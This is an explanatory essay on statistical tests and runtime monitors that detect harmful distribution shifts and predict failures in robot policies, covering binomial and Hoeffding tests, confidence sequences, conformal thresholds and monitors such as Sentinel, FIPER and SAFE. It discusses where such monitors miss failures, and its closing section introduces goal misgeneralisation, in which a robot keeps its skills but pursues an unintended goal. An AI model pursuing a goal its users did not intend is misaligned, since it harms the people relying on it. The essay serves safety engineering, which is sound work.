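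The second test starts from the opposite assumption, that the new conditions are worse. When C is below L, it computes exp(−2n(L − C)²). If this value is small enough, the verdict is "within distribution", which here means no worse than training. If neither test reaches its threshold, the verdict is "unknown". The two tests can't both succeed, because C can't be above U and below L at once.

An alternative version uses a confidence interval. It subtracts a margin γ = √(ln(1/δ′) / 2n) from C to allow for chance variation in the new runs, and declares harm if C − γ − U is positive. The probability of a false alarm is at most δ + δ′, where δ bounds the probability that U is wrong. A mirror-image calculation bounds how often the test declares harmful conditions harmless.

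This guarantee limits the share of harmless conditions that set off an alarm, not the share of alarms that are false. Suppose a company installs robots in 100 kitchens, five of which have harmful conditions, and the test catches all five. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, it will also flag about five of the other 95, so roughly half the alarms will be false.

### Ten runs against a 10% limit

Suppose a policy fails in at most 10% of runs under training conditions, and the robot makes ten attempts in a new kitchen. Because each attempt either succeeds or fails, the binomial distribution gives the exact probability of any number of failures. At a true failure rate of 10%, the probability of six or more is

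Σ (10 choose k) × 0.1ᵏ × 0.9¹⁰⁻ᵏ, for k from 6 to 10, ≈ 0.00015.

Six failures would therefore be very strong evidence of harm. Two or more failures would happen by chance about 26% of the time, so two failures are very weak evidence of it.

| Failures in ten runs | Exact binomial probability | Limit from exp(−2n(C − U)²) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.26 | 0.82 |
| 3 | 0.070 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.013 | 0.17 |
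| 5 | 0.0016 | 0.041 |
| 6 | 0.00015 | 0.0067 |

Farid and colleagues' formula is looser because it must cover any cost between 0 and 1, including graded costs. For six failures, it gives a p-value 46 times the exact one, though still far below 0.05. For four failures, the verdict depends on the method. The confidence-interval version is stricter still. With δ = 0.01 and δ′ = 0.04, its margin is 0.40, so it takes six failures to declare harm. With six failures, it also shows that the failure rate has risen by at least about ten percentage points.

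Small increases take many more runs to detect. With the looser formula, it takes about six runs to reach 0.05 if the robot fails in 60% of them, but about 150 if it fails in 20%, because the required number is inversely proportional to the square of the excess over the limit. The exact binomial test would need about 40 runs in the 20% case.

If the guaranteed limit on the failure rate is loose, the test can miss a harmful change however long it runs. Suppose the limit is 10%, and the policy's true failure rate rises from 3% in training to 9%. Failures have tripled, but the test misses this because the rate is still below the limit.

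### Mugs, bowls and a drone

Farid and colleagues trained a robot arm in simulation to pick up 500 mugs, using a depth image from an overhead camera. A run scored 0 if the arm lifted the mug ten centimetres without the gripper's palm touching it, and 1 otherwise. They report an upper limit of 0.1 with δ = 0.01. The formula above can't give a limit below 0.14 for 500 environments, so they presumably used a tighter form of the bound, such as the one in their proof.

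They then gave the arm bowls instead of mugs. Both versions of the test declared a harmful shift after four bowls in simulation and after three on a real arm, while new mugs caused no alarm. They also spread the mugs over a larger area than the ten-centimetre square used in training. With ten attempts per setting, the tests on the real arm declared harm only when the square was 50 centimetres wide. In simulation, the tests also declared harm at 40 centimetres.

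The second experiment used a small drone that sees a depth image and chooses among recorded manoeuvres to get past a set of cylinders. The cost depends on its smallest distance from an obstacle, d:

cost = max(0, 1 − d / d_threshold)

With a threshold of 500 millimetres, passing 250 millimetres from a cylinder incurs a penalty of 0.5, and staying more than 500 millimetres away incurs none. The researchers compared their tests with two standard detectors that use only the policy's outputs. One raises an alarm when the highest probability the policy assigns to any manoeuvre is low, and the other when the highest raw score is low.

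The most telling comparison used a harmless change. The training environments had nine obstacles, and the changed ones had four, in random positions. The expected cost was almost the same (0.02 lower). The researchers sampled sets of ten simulated runs and recorded how often each method raised an alarm:

| Method | Sets flagged after the harmless change |
|---|---|
| Probability of the preferred manoeuvre | 100% |
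| Largest raw score | 98.6% |
| Tests based on cost | 0.1% |

The comparison somewhat favors the cost-based tests, because they had access to the outcomes of the runs and the other detectors didn't. The other detectors also flagged more of the sets in which the cost had risen only slightly, where the cost-based tests often returned "unknown".

The researchers flew the real drone ten times in each setting. Neither having fewer obstacles nor moving from simulation to the real world caused an alarm, but wind from a fan at about five metres per second did. The drone's depth images can't show wind, so a detector that relied on the policy's outputs would probably have missed it. When the gaps between obstacles were narrower, the bound on the probability was about 0.19, so ten flights were too few to reach a conclusion.

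An engineer can choose which mistake to tolerate. In one simulated comparison, Farid and colleagues allowed a false-alarm rate of up to 90% while keeping the rate of false reassurance below 10%. The test then declared harm in many borderline cases, and it called conditions harmless only when the cost was well below the training cost. This suits a robot that can cause injuries, since a false reassurance could do much more harm than an unnecessary stop.

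### Checking after every run

These tests assume that someone fixes the number of runs in advance and checks the results once. An operator is more likely to check the failure count every day and stop the robot as soon as the count looks bad. Each check is another chance for the count to cross the threshold through bad luck.

Checking after every run makes a false alarm more likely than checking once. If a robot's failure rate is exactly 10%, an exact binomial test with a threshold of 0.05 gives a false alarm with probability 1.3% when applied once, after the tenth run. Applied after each of the ten runs, it gives one with probability 5.5%, because two failures in the first three runs, or three in the first eight, are enough to trigger it. The probability keeps rising with further checks, until a false alarm is practically certain.

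A plausible industrial rule can produce false warnings. *ROBOGATE* (2026) recommends tracking a picking robot's success rate over its last 100 cycles, with a warning if the rate falls by 5% and a critical alert if it falls by 10%. If those figures are percentage points and the robot normally succeeds in 95% of cycles, about 3% of 100-cycle windows will contain ten or more failures by chance, enough to trigger a warning. Over 10,000 cycles, the probability of at least one false warning is above 90%. That may be acceptable if a warning only prompts someone to look at the gripper, but it would be expensive if every warning stopped the line.

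One remedy is to divide the permitted error among the checks, so that each has a stricter threshold. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022) show in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* that this makes the test much less sensitive, because it does not account for successive checks sharing most of their data. Their own test uses a confidence sequence, a series of limits that are all valid at once with a stated probability, so the operator can check the results at any time without increasing the risk of a false alarm.

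Their test first computes an upper limit, U, on the model's expected cost from a held-out sample collected before deployment. This is easier to apply to a finished VLA than the PAC-Bayes method, because it doesn't require any special training. With Hoeffding's inequality, 50 failures in 1,000 test runs would give an upper limit of about 9% at 95% confidence. After each new run, the test updates a lower limit, L_t, on the average expected cost since deployment. It raises an alarm when

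L_t > U + ε,

where ε is an increase the operator is willing to accept. If the average never really rises by more than ε, the probability of ever raising an alarm is at most δ. The operator can also replace U + ε with a fixed limit, such as a failure rate of 20%.

Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, describe a related test as a betting game, which makes it easier to see why repeated looks do no harm. An imaginary gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and bets that the robot's expected cost is above a limit ε. (Here ε is the whole limit, not an addition to U.) After each run with cost z, the gambler's wealth is multiplied by

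1 + λ(z − ε),

where λ sets the size of the bet and may depend only on earlier runs. Take ε = 0.1 and λ = 2. A failure multiplies the wealth by 2.8, and a success multiplies it by 0.8. If the robot fails in exactly 10% of its runs, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 2.8 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1, so the game is fair.

A gambler who starts a fair game with 1 has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. Otherwise, a gambler who stopped on reaching 20 would make a profit on average, which a fair game doesn't allow. If the test raises an alarm when its wealth reaches 20, the probability of a false alarm is therefore at most 5%, however long the test runs. Three failures in a row at the start are enough to raise the alarm, since 2.8³ is about 22. Two failures in ten runs leave the wealth at about 1.3.

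A gambler who keeps the bet fixed can lose almost everything while the robot is doing well. If the bet stays at λ = 2 through 100 runs with only five failures, the gambler's wealth falls to about one ten-millionth of what it was, and the robot would have to fail very many times in a row for the gambler to recover. It is therefore sensible to bet less during good periods.

The test that Podkopaev and Ramdas propose has a similar weakness because it tracks an average over the whole period since deployment. Suppose a robot fails in 5% of its first 1,000 runs and in 30% after that, and the alarm is set for an average of 10%. Even if the failure rate were known exactly, the average wouldn't reach 10% until 250 runs after the change, with about 75 more failures. Timans and colleagues instead test whether the expected loss at any single moment exceeds the limit.

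*Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (Shekhar and Ramdas, 2023) computes two confidence sequences at each step, one forwards from the first observation and one backwards from the latest. The method raises an alarm when the two no longer overlap. The bound on its average detection delay no longer grows with the length of the earlier good period, but it still grows with the inverse square of the increase in harm, so an increase half as large takes about four times as long to detect.

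In exchange for this speed, false alarms will happen occasionally. With the error setting at 0.001, the test is guaranteed to run for an average of at least about 500 observations before a false alarm. Detection can still be slow. In one simulated example, the mean of the data rose by 0.4 standard deviations after observation 800, and the alarm came 464 observations later, which would be about nine days at 50 runs a day.

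Tests of this kind can show whether a visible change is harmful. Podkopaev and Ramdas trained a small network on images of handwritten digits, then blurred the digits, shifted them sideways or drew zigzags over them. Only shifting consistently raised the error rate by more than the permitted ten points, although to a person it looks like the mildest of the three changes. They also tested a model on photographs with three levels of added fog, and only the heaviest level was consistently harmful.

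On real robots, a test for change may never detect one. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026) compared several ways to monitor VLAs after an unannounced switch in conditions. One method reset the monitor whenever such a test detected a change. The test never detected a change for three of the four VLAs, so for those three the method performed exactly like a monitor that had not been updated.

### When nobody records the outcome

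All of these calculations require the outcome of each run. A person can observe the outcome at a test bench, but a household robot may work alone, and its owner won't record the result of every task.

In *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024) replace the missing outcomes with estimates from a second model, which they train to predict the first model's error from the input alone. These estimates are poor, so the researchers choose a cut-off above which an estimate usually indicates a large true error. They then track the share of inputs whose estimates exceed it, rather than the average estimate.

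In an invented example, suppose 10% of a robot's runs before deployment had large errors. The second model flagged 10% of runs, and 2% of all runs were false flags. After deployment it flags 25%. If false flags still make up at most 2% of runs, at least 23% now have large errors. (The real test also subtracts margins for chance.)

The guarantee depends on Amoukou and colleagues' assumption that false flags are, on average, no more common in use than they were before deployment. They acknowledge that this won't always hold exactly. In their experiments, they chose cut-offs that kept false flags below 20% of all flags before the data shifted. Afterwards, the proportion was almost always below 25% but sometimes reached 40%.

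For a robot, harmless novelty is the obvious threat to this assumption. An error estimator trained without purple carrots may predict errors on every purple carrot, even if the arm handles them well. The monitor would then raise an alarm at a harmless change, which cost-based tests are meant to avoid. The monitor would also miss a wet carrot that looks dry.

The results are encouraging but come from tables of data and photographs, not robots. Across four datasets and more than 7,000 artificial shifts, the method detected 83% of the shifts that the same test detected when given the true errors, and 11% of its alarms were false. Averaging the estimated errors detected 67%, and 41% of its alarms were false. These detection rates refer to different sets of harmful shifts, because a rise in the average error is a different event from a rise in the number of large errors. On US census data, where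 the shifts were real differences between states and years, the method found 48% of the harmful shifts, with about 2% of its alarms false, while averaging found 1% of the harmful shifts.

A less risky approach is to check a small number of runs properly. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, combine a few true outcomes with many guesses. In its simplest form, their estimate is

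average cost according to the guesses + (true average − guessed average, on the checked runs).

Suppose a vision model judges 1,000 of the robot's runs from the final camera image and counts 12% as failures. A person and the model then both judge another 100 runs, and the person finds 15 failures while the model finds 10. The model undercounts by 5 failures per 100 runs, so the corrected estimate is 17%.

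The correction makes the estimate right on average, however bad the vision model's guesses are. The false-alarm guarantee therefore needs no assumption about their quality, which is a major advantage over monitoring without true outcomes. Bad guesses only make the estimate noisier, which delays the alarm, and a setting in the full formula gives the guesses less weight when they have been unhelpful. The guarantee requires the checked runs to be a fair sample, so the correction will be wrong if the owner reports only spectacular failures.

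The time saved in the experiments was modest. Zhang and colleagues gave their monitor one true label and 15 unlabelled examples at each step. As they added noise to the photographs, the true error rate passed the permitted level at step 600. Their monitor raised an alarm at about step 760, compared with about step 800 for a monitor with only the true labels. A monitor with no labels never raised an alarm. In a second test, a language model answered questions that became harder at step 200. Its error rate passed the permitted level at step 280, and the alarms came at about step 500 with the guesses and 530 without. Alarms came earlier when the guesses were better, at step 450 on average with the strongest of five models supplying them and step 509 with the weakest. The researchers name robotics as a direction for future work.

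### Failures have to happen first

The most serious objection is that a test of this kind can't raise an alarm until the robot has done badly, which would be unacceptable for a robot that carries hot tea past a child. With a 10% limit on the failure rate and a significance threshold of 0.05, even the exact test needs at least two failures, because a robot at the limit has a 10% chance of failing on its first attempt. If the change is only moderately harmful, the robot may fail dozens of times before the alarm. Farid and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest predicting the robot's performance instead.

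A graded cost reduces the damage needed to show that a change is harmful. In the obstacle experiment, the drone could be seen to be doing worse without hitting a cylinder, because a pass at 150 millimetres already had a cost of 0.7. A kitchen robot's cost could similarly include how far the cup tilts or how hard the gripper presses. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) reports that such measures also reduce the number of runs needed to compare two robot policies. But near misses are only a useful warning if they become more common when accidents do, and a robot may grip a cup steadily until it drops it.

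An installer can also test the robot where failures do little harm. Before handing over an arm in a new kitchen, the installer could have it move ten carrots. If it dropped four, that would be a good reason to keep it switched off. For dangerous tasks, the installer could use beads instead of hot liquid. The trial would cover only the changes present that day, so the installer would learn little about what happens when a motor wears out a year later.

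### Harms that the cost leaves out

The test needs a measurable cost. Farid and colleagues call this a relatively benign assumption, because a depth sensor can measure the distance to an obstacle and a camera or force sensor can check a grasp. That is fair for their two tasks, but it is much less clear how a robot would measure whether it has tidied a room properly. An automatic judge may also become less accurate in the same new conditions that make the robot fail. If dim light hides dropped carrots from both the robot and the judge, the measured failure rate could stay the same while the true rate rises.

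Even an accurate cost covers only what its designer put in it, so a dancing robot's cost has to include injuries as well as choreography. Even then, the test isn't a good way to prevent injuries, because it can detect a rise in injuries only after someone has been hurt. If serious injuries should occur less than once in 100,000 runs, even one in the first 1,000 would be significant evidence of a problem.

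Averages can also hide harm to particular tasks. *RoboCasa-Shift* (2026) tested a VLA on simulated household tasks under several kinds of change. When the lighting changed, success rose on some tasks and fell on others, so an average effect near zero didn't mean that individual tasks were unaffected. An owner might object to a robot dropping more knives even if it drops fewer carrots. Separate tests for each task or type of harm would reveal such problems, but each test would have fewer runs, and the designer would have to divide the permitted false alarms among them.

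A drop in performance doesn't identify its cause either. The motor may have worn out, or the household may have started buying baby carrots, which the arm always handled badly. *WATCH* (2025) describes a monitor that tries to distinguish such causes. It adapts to mild changes in the inputs. When it detects a harmful shift, it diagnoses whether the relation between inputs and correct outputs has changed or the inputs are too far from the training data for it to adapt. That would help a technician decide whether to repair the robot or collect new data.

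Tests based on task performance are most useful where failures do little harm, happen often enough to count and are easy to record. A warehouse robot that picks thousands of parcels a day is close to ideal, because a scale or barcode scanner can register each mistake and a dropped parcel rarely injures anyone. A fleet of household robots could pool its results, although the average might hide one home where the robot keeps failing. A single household robot that folds laundry twice a week would take months to provide enough evidence of a decline, unless the decline was drastic. For surgery, driving or work near children, these tests can help people review past performance, but the robot also needs physical safeguards and an alarm that comes before the failure.

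## Predicting failure during a run

To stop a robot before it spills tea, a runtime monitor has to judge a single run while the robot is still moving. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026), a survey, distinguishes between monitors that only detect errors using past measurements and monitors that also forecast what happens next. An alarm when the cup slips only helps with cleaning up, but an alarm while the grip is going wrong might prevent the spill. Many monitors described as predicting failure mostly detect errors using past measurements.

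### Erratic robots and stalled robots

*Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) describes a monitor called Sentinel that looks for two kinds of failure. In the first, the robot acts erratically and keeps changing its plan, for example switching between passing an obstacle on the left and on the right. In the second, it moves steadily but makes no progress, because it has stalled, drifted away or confidently put an object in the wrong place. Erratic movement needs a fast alarm because it can knock things over, but a stalled robot can usually wait.

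Sentinel detects erratic behaviour by comparing successive plans. Suppose a policy plans 16 actions, carries out eight and then plans again. The last eight actions of the old plan and the first eight of the new one cover the same moments, so they should roughly agree. But two good plans can also differ, because the policy chooses randomly among several good ways to do the task. Sentinel therefore samples a whole batch of plans each time and measures the statistical distance D between the old batch and the new one. If half the plans in each batch pass to the left of a salt shaker and half to the right, D is close to zero. If all the old plans pass to the left and all the new ones to the right, D is large. The score is the running total

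ηₜ = D₁ + D₂ + … + Dₜ,

and the monitor raises an alarm when η crosses a threshold. As with the cumulative-sum rule, the total can reveal small disagreements that persist.

A robot that smoothly carries the carrot to the wrong place has a low score, so Sentinel also sends the video of the run so far to a vision-language model, a general-purpose model that takes images and text. The prompt describes the task and gives the elapsed time and the time limit. The model reasons about the robot's progress and then answers "ok" or "failure". It needs the video. In a simulated box-closing task, OpenAI's GPT-4o classified every run as a failure when it received only a single image. GPT-4o took 14 seconds on average to respond, which is fast enough when a robot has stalled but too slow when a cup is falling.

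In simulated tests where most failures were steady, comparing plans caught 44% of the failures and the full monitor caught 93%. Agia and colleagues also tested these methods on ten successful and ten failed runs of a real mobile robot that had to push a chair into position. Comparing plans caught eight of the failures and GPT-4o caught nine. Together they caught all ten, with one false alarm.

Later work has mostly tried to reduce the computation that both parts need. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) found that the plan comparison took 1.45 seconds per step with 256 sampled plans, which is too slow to control most robots. *VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) uses only the one plan that the policy has already produced. It divides the average disagreement between old and new positions by the distance the new plan covers, so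 a disagreement of one centimetre scores 0.05 in a 20-centimetre movement but 0.5 in a delicate two-centimetre one. It then smooths the score over time, because a robot may change its plan once for a good reason. This worked better than comparing batches of plans on nearly all of the paper's real tasks.

Replacing the vision-language model with a small network that uses a VLA's internal features has also looked promising. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared such a network with Qwen3-VL-8B, an open vision-language model, on ten simulated tasks. The small network had a balanced accuracy of 84% and took a millisecond per step, while Qwen had 71% and took 2.3 seconds. Balanced accuracy averages the share of failures caught and the share of successful runs not flagged, so a detector that always raises an alarm scores 50%. The test counted a run as flagged if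 Qwen reported failure even once, which may have produced many false alarms, and a larger model might have done better.

### Choosing the threshold

Most of these monitors set their thresholds by conformal calibration, which requires only successful runs. The engineer lets the finished policy run until it has succeeded n times and notes the highest score in each successful run. For a target false-alarm rate α, the threshold is the score in position

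⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

when the n scores are in ascending order. The brackets mean rounding up. With 19 runs and a 5% target, the position is 19, so the threshold is the highest of the 19 scores. With 99 runs, it is the 95th.

Suppose the robot then completes a 20th successful run under the same conditions. Each of the 20 runs is equally likely to have the highest score, so the new run has a 5% chance of scoring higher than the other 19. With 99 calibration runs, the new run causes a false alarm only if it ranks among the top five of 100, which again has a 5% chance. This holds for any score, even one that is useless for predicting failure, as long as the runs are exchangeable, meaning that their order has no bearing on their scores.

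The 5% is an average over all the sets of calibration runs the engineer could have collected. A particular set of 19 may, by chance, contain only low scores. The chance that the resulting false-alarm rate is above 10% is about 14% with 19 runs and 2.5% with 99. With fewer than 19 runs, no threshold can guarantee 5%. Agia and colleagues calibrated the chair-pushing monitor on ten runs, which can guarantee at best a rate of 1 in 11, or about 9%.

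A single threshold for the whole run has to be high enough for the hardest moment, such as the grasp, so it may be too lenient at the start. Xu and colleagues use a threshold that varies over time. They average the scores of successful runs at each moment, then add a margin wide enough that a new successful run should stay below the threshold from start to finish with probability 1 − α. Taking the 95th percentile of the scores at each moment separately would be simpler, but it would limit false alarms to 5% only at each moment, and the chance of at least one during the whole run could be higher.

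Installing a new lamp, moving the camera or retraining the policy can invalidate the guarantee. If the new light adds a little to every score, for example, a new successful run is more likely than 1 in 20 to have the highest score, and the old runs aren't enough to work out how much more likely. The guarantee also doesn't cover missed failures, since a monitor that never raises an alarm meets any false-alarm target. Agia and colleagues point out that a guarantee about catching failures would require failed runs for calibration too.

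### Learning from successful runs only

Failures are hard to collect and hard to list in advance, so some monitors are trained only on successful runs. One example is FAIL-Detect, by Xu and colleagues. Its most reliable score uses a network trained to turn observations from successful demonstrations into random noise with a bell-shaped distribution. The network turns familiar observations into typical noise but should place unfamiliar ones far from the centre of the distribution, so the score is the squared distance from the centre.

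They tested several scores on four simulated tasks and on a real two-armed robot that folded a towel and cleaned up a spill. Balanced accuracy averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on the real robot. These figures are somewhat inflated because they use whichever score did best in each setting, which an engineer wouldn't know in advance.

*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) describes FIPER, a monitor that raises an alarm only if recent observations are unfamiliar and the policy's choice of action is also uncertain. It requires both because a policy can often handle an unfamiliar scene.

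One method uses two networks to measure how unfamiliar an observation is. The first has random weights that never change, and the second is trained to reproduce the first network's output on observations from successful runs. Because the second network was not trained on unfamiliar observations, its output there tends to be wrong, and the size of the error is the unfamiliarity score.

FIPER measures uncertainty by sampling many plans and calculating their entropy, which is low when the plans fall into a few tight groups and high when they are scattered. Variance would be misleading because if half the plans reach for a cup on the left and half for one on the right, the variance is large even though every plan is sensible. FIPER adds up both scores over a short window of recent steps, so one odd camera image has little effect.

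FIPER raises an alarm only when both signs are present. Across three simulated and two real tasks, it caught 91% of failures, and 65% of successful runs finished without an alarm. When either sign was enough, the monitor caught every failure, but only 5% of successful runs finished without an alarm.

FIPER got its best result with simple moment-by-moment percentile thresholds, which the guarantee doesn't cover. Averaged over false-alarm targets from 1% to 10%, these thresholds set off the alarm in 35% of successful runs. A threshold of the kind the guarantee covers set it off in 16% of successful runs and caught 72% of failures. Even 16% is above the highest target, probably partly because the tests included altered objects and scenes. Römer and colleagues also used the same runs to train the unfamiliarity score and to calibrate it, although the guarantee strictly requires separate runs.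 A monitor tends to give lower scores to runs it has already learned from, so a threshold based on them may be too low.

### Using the policy's internal features

A VLA's last layer turns its features into actions. *SAFE* (2025) reports that when one VLA began to fail on different tasks, its features moved into the same region, which the paper calls a "failure zone". It trains a small network on features from successful and failed runs to estimate how likely the current run is to fail. If tasks share the zone, the network should also work on tasks with no recorded failures.

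To test this on a real arm, the researchers collected 30 successful and 30 failed runs on each of 13 tasks, and kept three of the tasks out of the network's training. On the arm, the network did best of the methods they compared. In simulation, its lead was modest. Its average AUROC, which compares the scores of failed and successful runs, was 0.78 on tasks left out of training, against 0.74 for the best score based on distances between features. On some combinations of policy and task, the distance-based scores did slightly better.

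The method labels every moment of a failed run as a failure, although much of the run may have gone well. In an example from Park and colleagues, a robot picks up a carrot correctly and fails only when placing it in a bowl. Their method, Hide-and-Seek, also trains on runs labelled only as successes or failures, but it doesn't label every moment of a failed run as a failure. Training pushes the highest score in each failed run above the highest score in each successful one. It then finds the sharpest rise in the failed run's score and pushes the average after that point above the average before it.

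On a real arm controlled by π0.5, Hide-and-Seek reached a balanced accuracy of 91% on cube tasks and 97% on kitchen tasks that were left out of its training. The network from *SAFE* reached 80% and 88%. These results are averages over false-alarm targets of 15%, 20% and 25%, and false alarms at those rates would often interrupt the robot in a real kitchen.

Seligmann and colleagues use the same sort of features but need no examples of failure. They calculate the Mahalanobis distance between the current features and those that the VLA produces on its fine-tuning data. VLAs such as π0.5 generate each plan from random noise, which also affects the features, so the monitor always uses the same noise for this calculation. Any change in the distance must then come from the observation or instruction. VLA-FAIL raises an alarm if either this distance or the disagreement between plans is too high.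 Together, the two checks add about a millisecond to the 77 milliseconds that π0.5 needs for each plan.

In six real tasks, plan disagreement and feature distance caught different failures. Plan disagreement worked well when the robot became jerky, while feature distance was better when the robot kept repeating the same attempt or made a stock movement that didn't fit the scene. An alarm triggered by either sign can catch both kinds of failure, but it also produces the false alarms of both. On a kitchen task with π0.5, adding feature distance to plan disagreement lowered average precision from 0.99 to 0.74, and feature distance alone scored 0.62. (Average precision measures how many alarms are correct across all thresholds, with 1 as a perfect score.)

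### Predicting the consequences of an action

A world model is a network that predicts what will happen after a given action, so a monitor that uses one could in principle raise an alarm before the robot moves. *Foresight* (2026) starts with a network already trained to summarise video. It trains a second network to predict how that summary will change after the robot's next actions, and a third to recognise failure from the predictions. In one simulated run, the robot dropped a book it was supposed to put in a desk caddy. The monitor raised an alarm before the run ended, as the predicted states moved further from the observed ones.

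*ReAP* (2026) estimates the risk of each short sequence of actions before the robot carries it out. It uses examples of failure to decide what its world model should predict, while *Foresight* uses them only after training its world model. *ReAP* takes 81 milliseconds per decision, including the policy's calculation. *Foresight* takes 184 milliseconds excluding that calculation, but the two were timed on different hardware and with different prediction lengths.

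This approach seems best suited to handling hot tea, because the robot can reject a bad action instead of reporting it. However, the prediction is only as accurate as the world model, and an unfamiliar kitchen may make both the world model and the policy unreliable.

*ActFovea* (2026) checks whether the camera image is consistent with the robot's motion. It concentrates on the part of the image where the gripper will touch something and on the path ahead, then checks a proposed correction against the planned movement before accepting it. The reported benefit is in task success, not detection accuracy. The method raised success by 7.0 percentage points when the researchers made the robot's actions drift and by 9.8 points when they delayed its images. Without the check against the planned movement, the changes were −1.2 and +2.3 points, so most of the benefit came from that check.

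### How early the alarms come

The table gives results from real robots. The tasks, policies and thresholds differ, so it isn't a ranking.

| Monitor | Policy | Real tasks | Balanced accuracy | Average time of alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentinel, in Agia and colleagues | Diffusion policy | Pushing a chair | 95% | 9.6 seconds |
| FAIL-Detect, in Xu and colleagues | Diffusion and flow-matching policies | Folding a towel, cleaning a spill | about 74% | Usually before a successful run would have ended |
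| FIPER, in Römer and colleagues | Diffusion policies | Pushing a chair; folding a rope into a pretzel | 96%; 85% | 27% and 33% of the time limit |
| Hide-and-Seek, in Park and colleagues | π0.5 | New cube tasks; new kitchen tasks | 91%; 97% | About 25% and 20% of the run (calculated) |

Diffusion and flow-matching policies generate a plan by gradually refining random noise. Park and colleagues don't give the alarm times in the last row directly, but the times follow from the gap between balanced accuracy and a second measure that gives less credit to later alarms. FIPER's figures are probably a little optimistic, because the researchers chose its window length and threshold type using results on the same tasks. They did the same for the methods they compared it with.

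A monitor can achieve high accuracy while doing little more than timing the run. Failed runs often continue until the time limit, while successful ones stop early, so a score that can only rise will tend to end higher in failed runs even if the robot behaves normally. Römer and colleagues found that adding up scores over the whole run detected failures mainly for this reason. In the simulations by Xu and colleagues, Sentinel's plan comparison nearly always raised its alarm after the average successful run would have finished. If a robot normally puts a carrot on a plate within 20 seconds, a timer set to 30 seconds would catch many of the same failures. Studies of new monitors should include a timer as a baseline.

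It is also unclear how many alarms come before the failure rather than during it. Agia and colleagues state that Sentinel is meant to detect failures as they happen. FAIL-Detect raised alarms when a square part slipped out of the gripper and when a robot dropped a hammer. Examples in *SAFE* include alarms after the policy had frozen and after an object had slipped, although the paper also finds that some alarms may come before a person would have stepped in. An alarm a quarter of the way through a run can still come after the failure, because the robot may have already dropped the cup and then spend the rest of the run trying to pick it up.

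### Unfamiliar runs that succeeded

Several of these experiments also test whether departure predicts failure, because they ran the same policy in familiar and altered scenes and recorded which runs succeeded. The clearest case is a simulated task in which two robots close a box. Agia and colleagues used features from three networks to score how much the images differed from those in earlier successful runs, and compared the scores. The policy succeeded in 91% of runs with familiar boxes and in 41% after the researchers changed the boxes' size and shape.

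| Score | Failures caught, familiar boxes | Successes flagged, familiar boxes | Failures caught, changed boxes | Successes flagged, changed boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image features from the policy | 25% | 2% | 100% | 100% |
| Image features from CLIP | 100% | 5% | 100% | 100% |
| Image features from ResNet | 100% | 5% | 100% | 100% |
| Comparison of successive plans | 100% | 6% | 99% | 7% |

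CLIP and ResNet are networks trained on general collections of images. With changed boxes, all three unfamiliarity scores flagged every run, whether or not the robots closed the box. The scores correctly detected the change but did not indicate which runs would fail. Comparing plans still separated the failures from the successes. With familiar boxes, the score based on the policy's own features missed most of the failures, though few runs failed.

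Unfamiliarity predicted failure much better in a simulated task where the robot pushes a T-shaped block into position. Agia and colleagues found that image similarity performed strongly there and concluded that unfamiliar states happened to coincide with failure in that task. But the result depends on how unfamiliarity is measured. On data from the same study, Römer and colleagues' unfamiliarity score had a balanced accuracy of only 55% when used alone, because it raised alarms almost immediately in most runs. Their uncertainty score had a balanced accuracy of 71%.

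Xu and colleagues saw the same contrast within one study. In simulation, they raised the camera by ten centimetres partway through a run, and thresholds calibrated in the original conditions still worked well. On the real robot, they crumpled the towel and put an unfamiliar spatula beside it, or asked the robot to clean up with a green towel when the demonstrations had used only white and grey ones. With the original thresholds, most of the scores flagged nearly every run. Recalibrating on successful runs from the altered scene helped, but someone must first know about the change and collect those runs.

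They suggest that some of the flagged successes should perhaps count as failures, because the robot was often slow or jittery. This has some merit, since an owner may well object to a robot that takes three minutes to fold a towel. But the quality standard has to be set before anyone looks at the alarms, or the link between departure and failure becomes circular.

Unfamiliarity is even harder to use as a sign of failure on new tasks, because nearly everything about them is unfamiliar. Park and colleagues measured how well Mahalanobis distance detected OpenVLA's failures in simulation. Its balanced accuracy was 67% on tasks included in the monitor's training and 51%, about chance, on other tasks. In one of its simulated tests, *SAFE* found that the distance score's AUROC fell similarly, from 0.88 to 0.53, while its own classifier's fell only from 0.90 to 0.85. The distance score fell this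 far even though both studies gave it examples of failure to compare against. *SAFE* argues that a generalist robot will often meet unseen tasks, and that a monitor shouldn't treat them as failures just because they are new.

Many of these scores also measure departure from successful runs, which isn't the same as departure from the training data. Römer and colleagues sorted runs by whether the scene was familiar and whether the robot succeeded. On average, their unfamiliarity score was higher for failures in familiar scenes than for successes in altered ones, probably because a failing robot soon reaches states that no successful run contains, such as a carrot on the floor. The score would then rise even if the training data included many dropped carrots. This makes the score better at warning of failure, but weaker evidence that leaving the training data causes failure.

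It therefore makes sense to check for unfamiliarity first, then use a second test to decide whether it matters. FIPER uses the policy's uncertainty for the second test. *Failure Identification in Imitation Learning Via Statistical and Semantic Filtering* (2026) uses a vision-language model. Its monitor compares the current images with expert demonstrations, and when the difference crosses a conformal threshold, the vision-language model checks whether it threatens the task. For example, the model could dismiss an alarm caused by a new tablecloth but keep one caused by a dropped plate.

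A second check like this can only remove alarms, so it doesn't help when the robot fails without looking unusual. Seligmann and colleagues acknowledge that VLA-FAIL can miss a robot that confidently stops or ignores its instruction, because the robot's features and plans may both look normal. If the owner asks the robot to put the carrot on the plate and it smoothly puts it in the sink, a monitor has to compare the result with the request to detect the failure.

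## Recognising competent pursuit of the wrong task

The arm that put the carrot in the sink can still find, grasp and carry things. Researchers call it goal misgeneralisation when an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues an unintended goal. This case best fits the proposal that a robot misbehaves when it performs a task its training did not cover.

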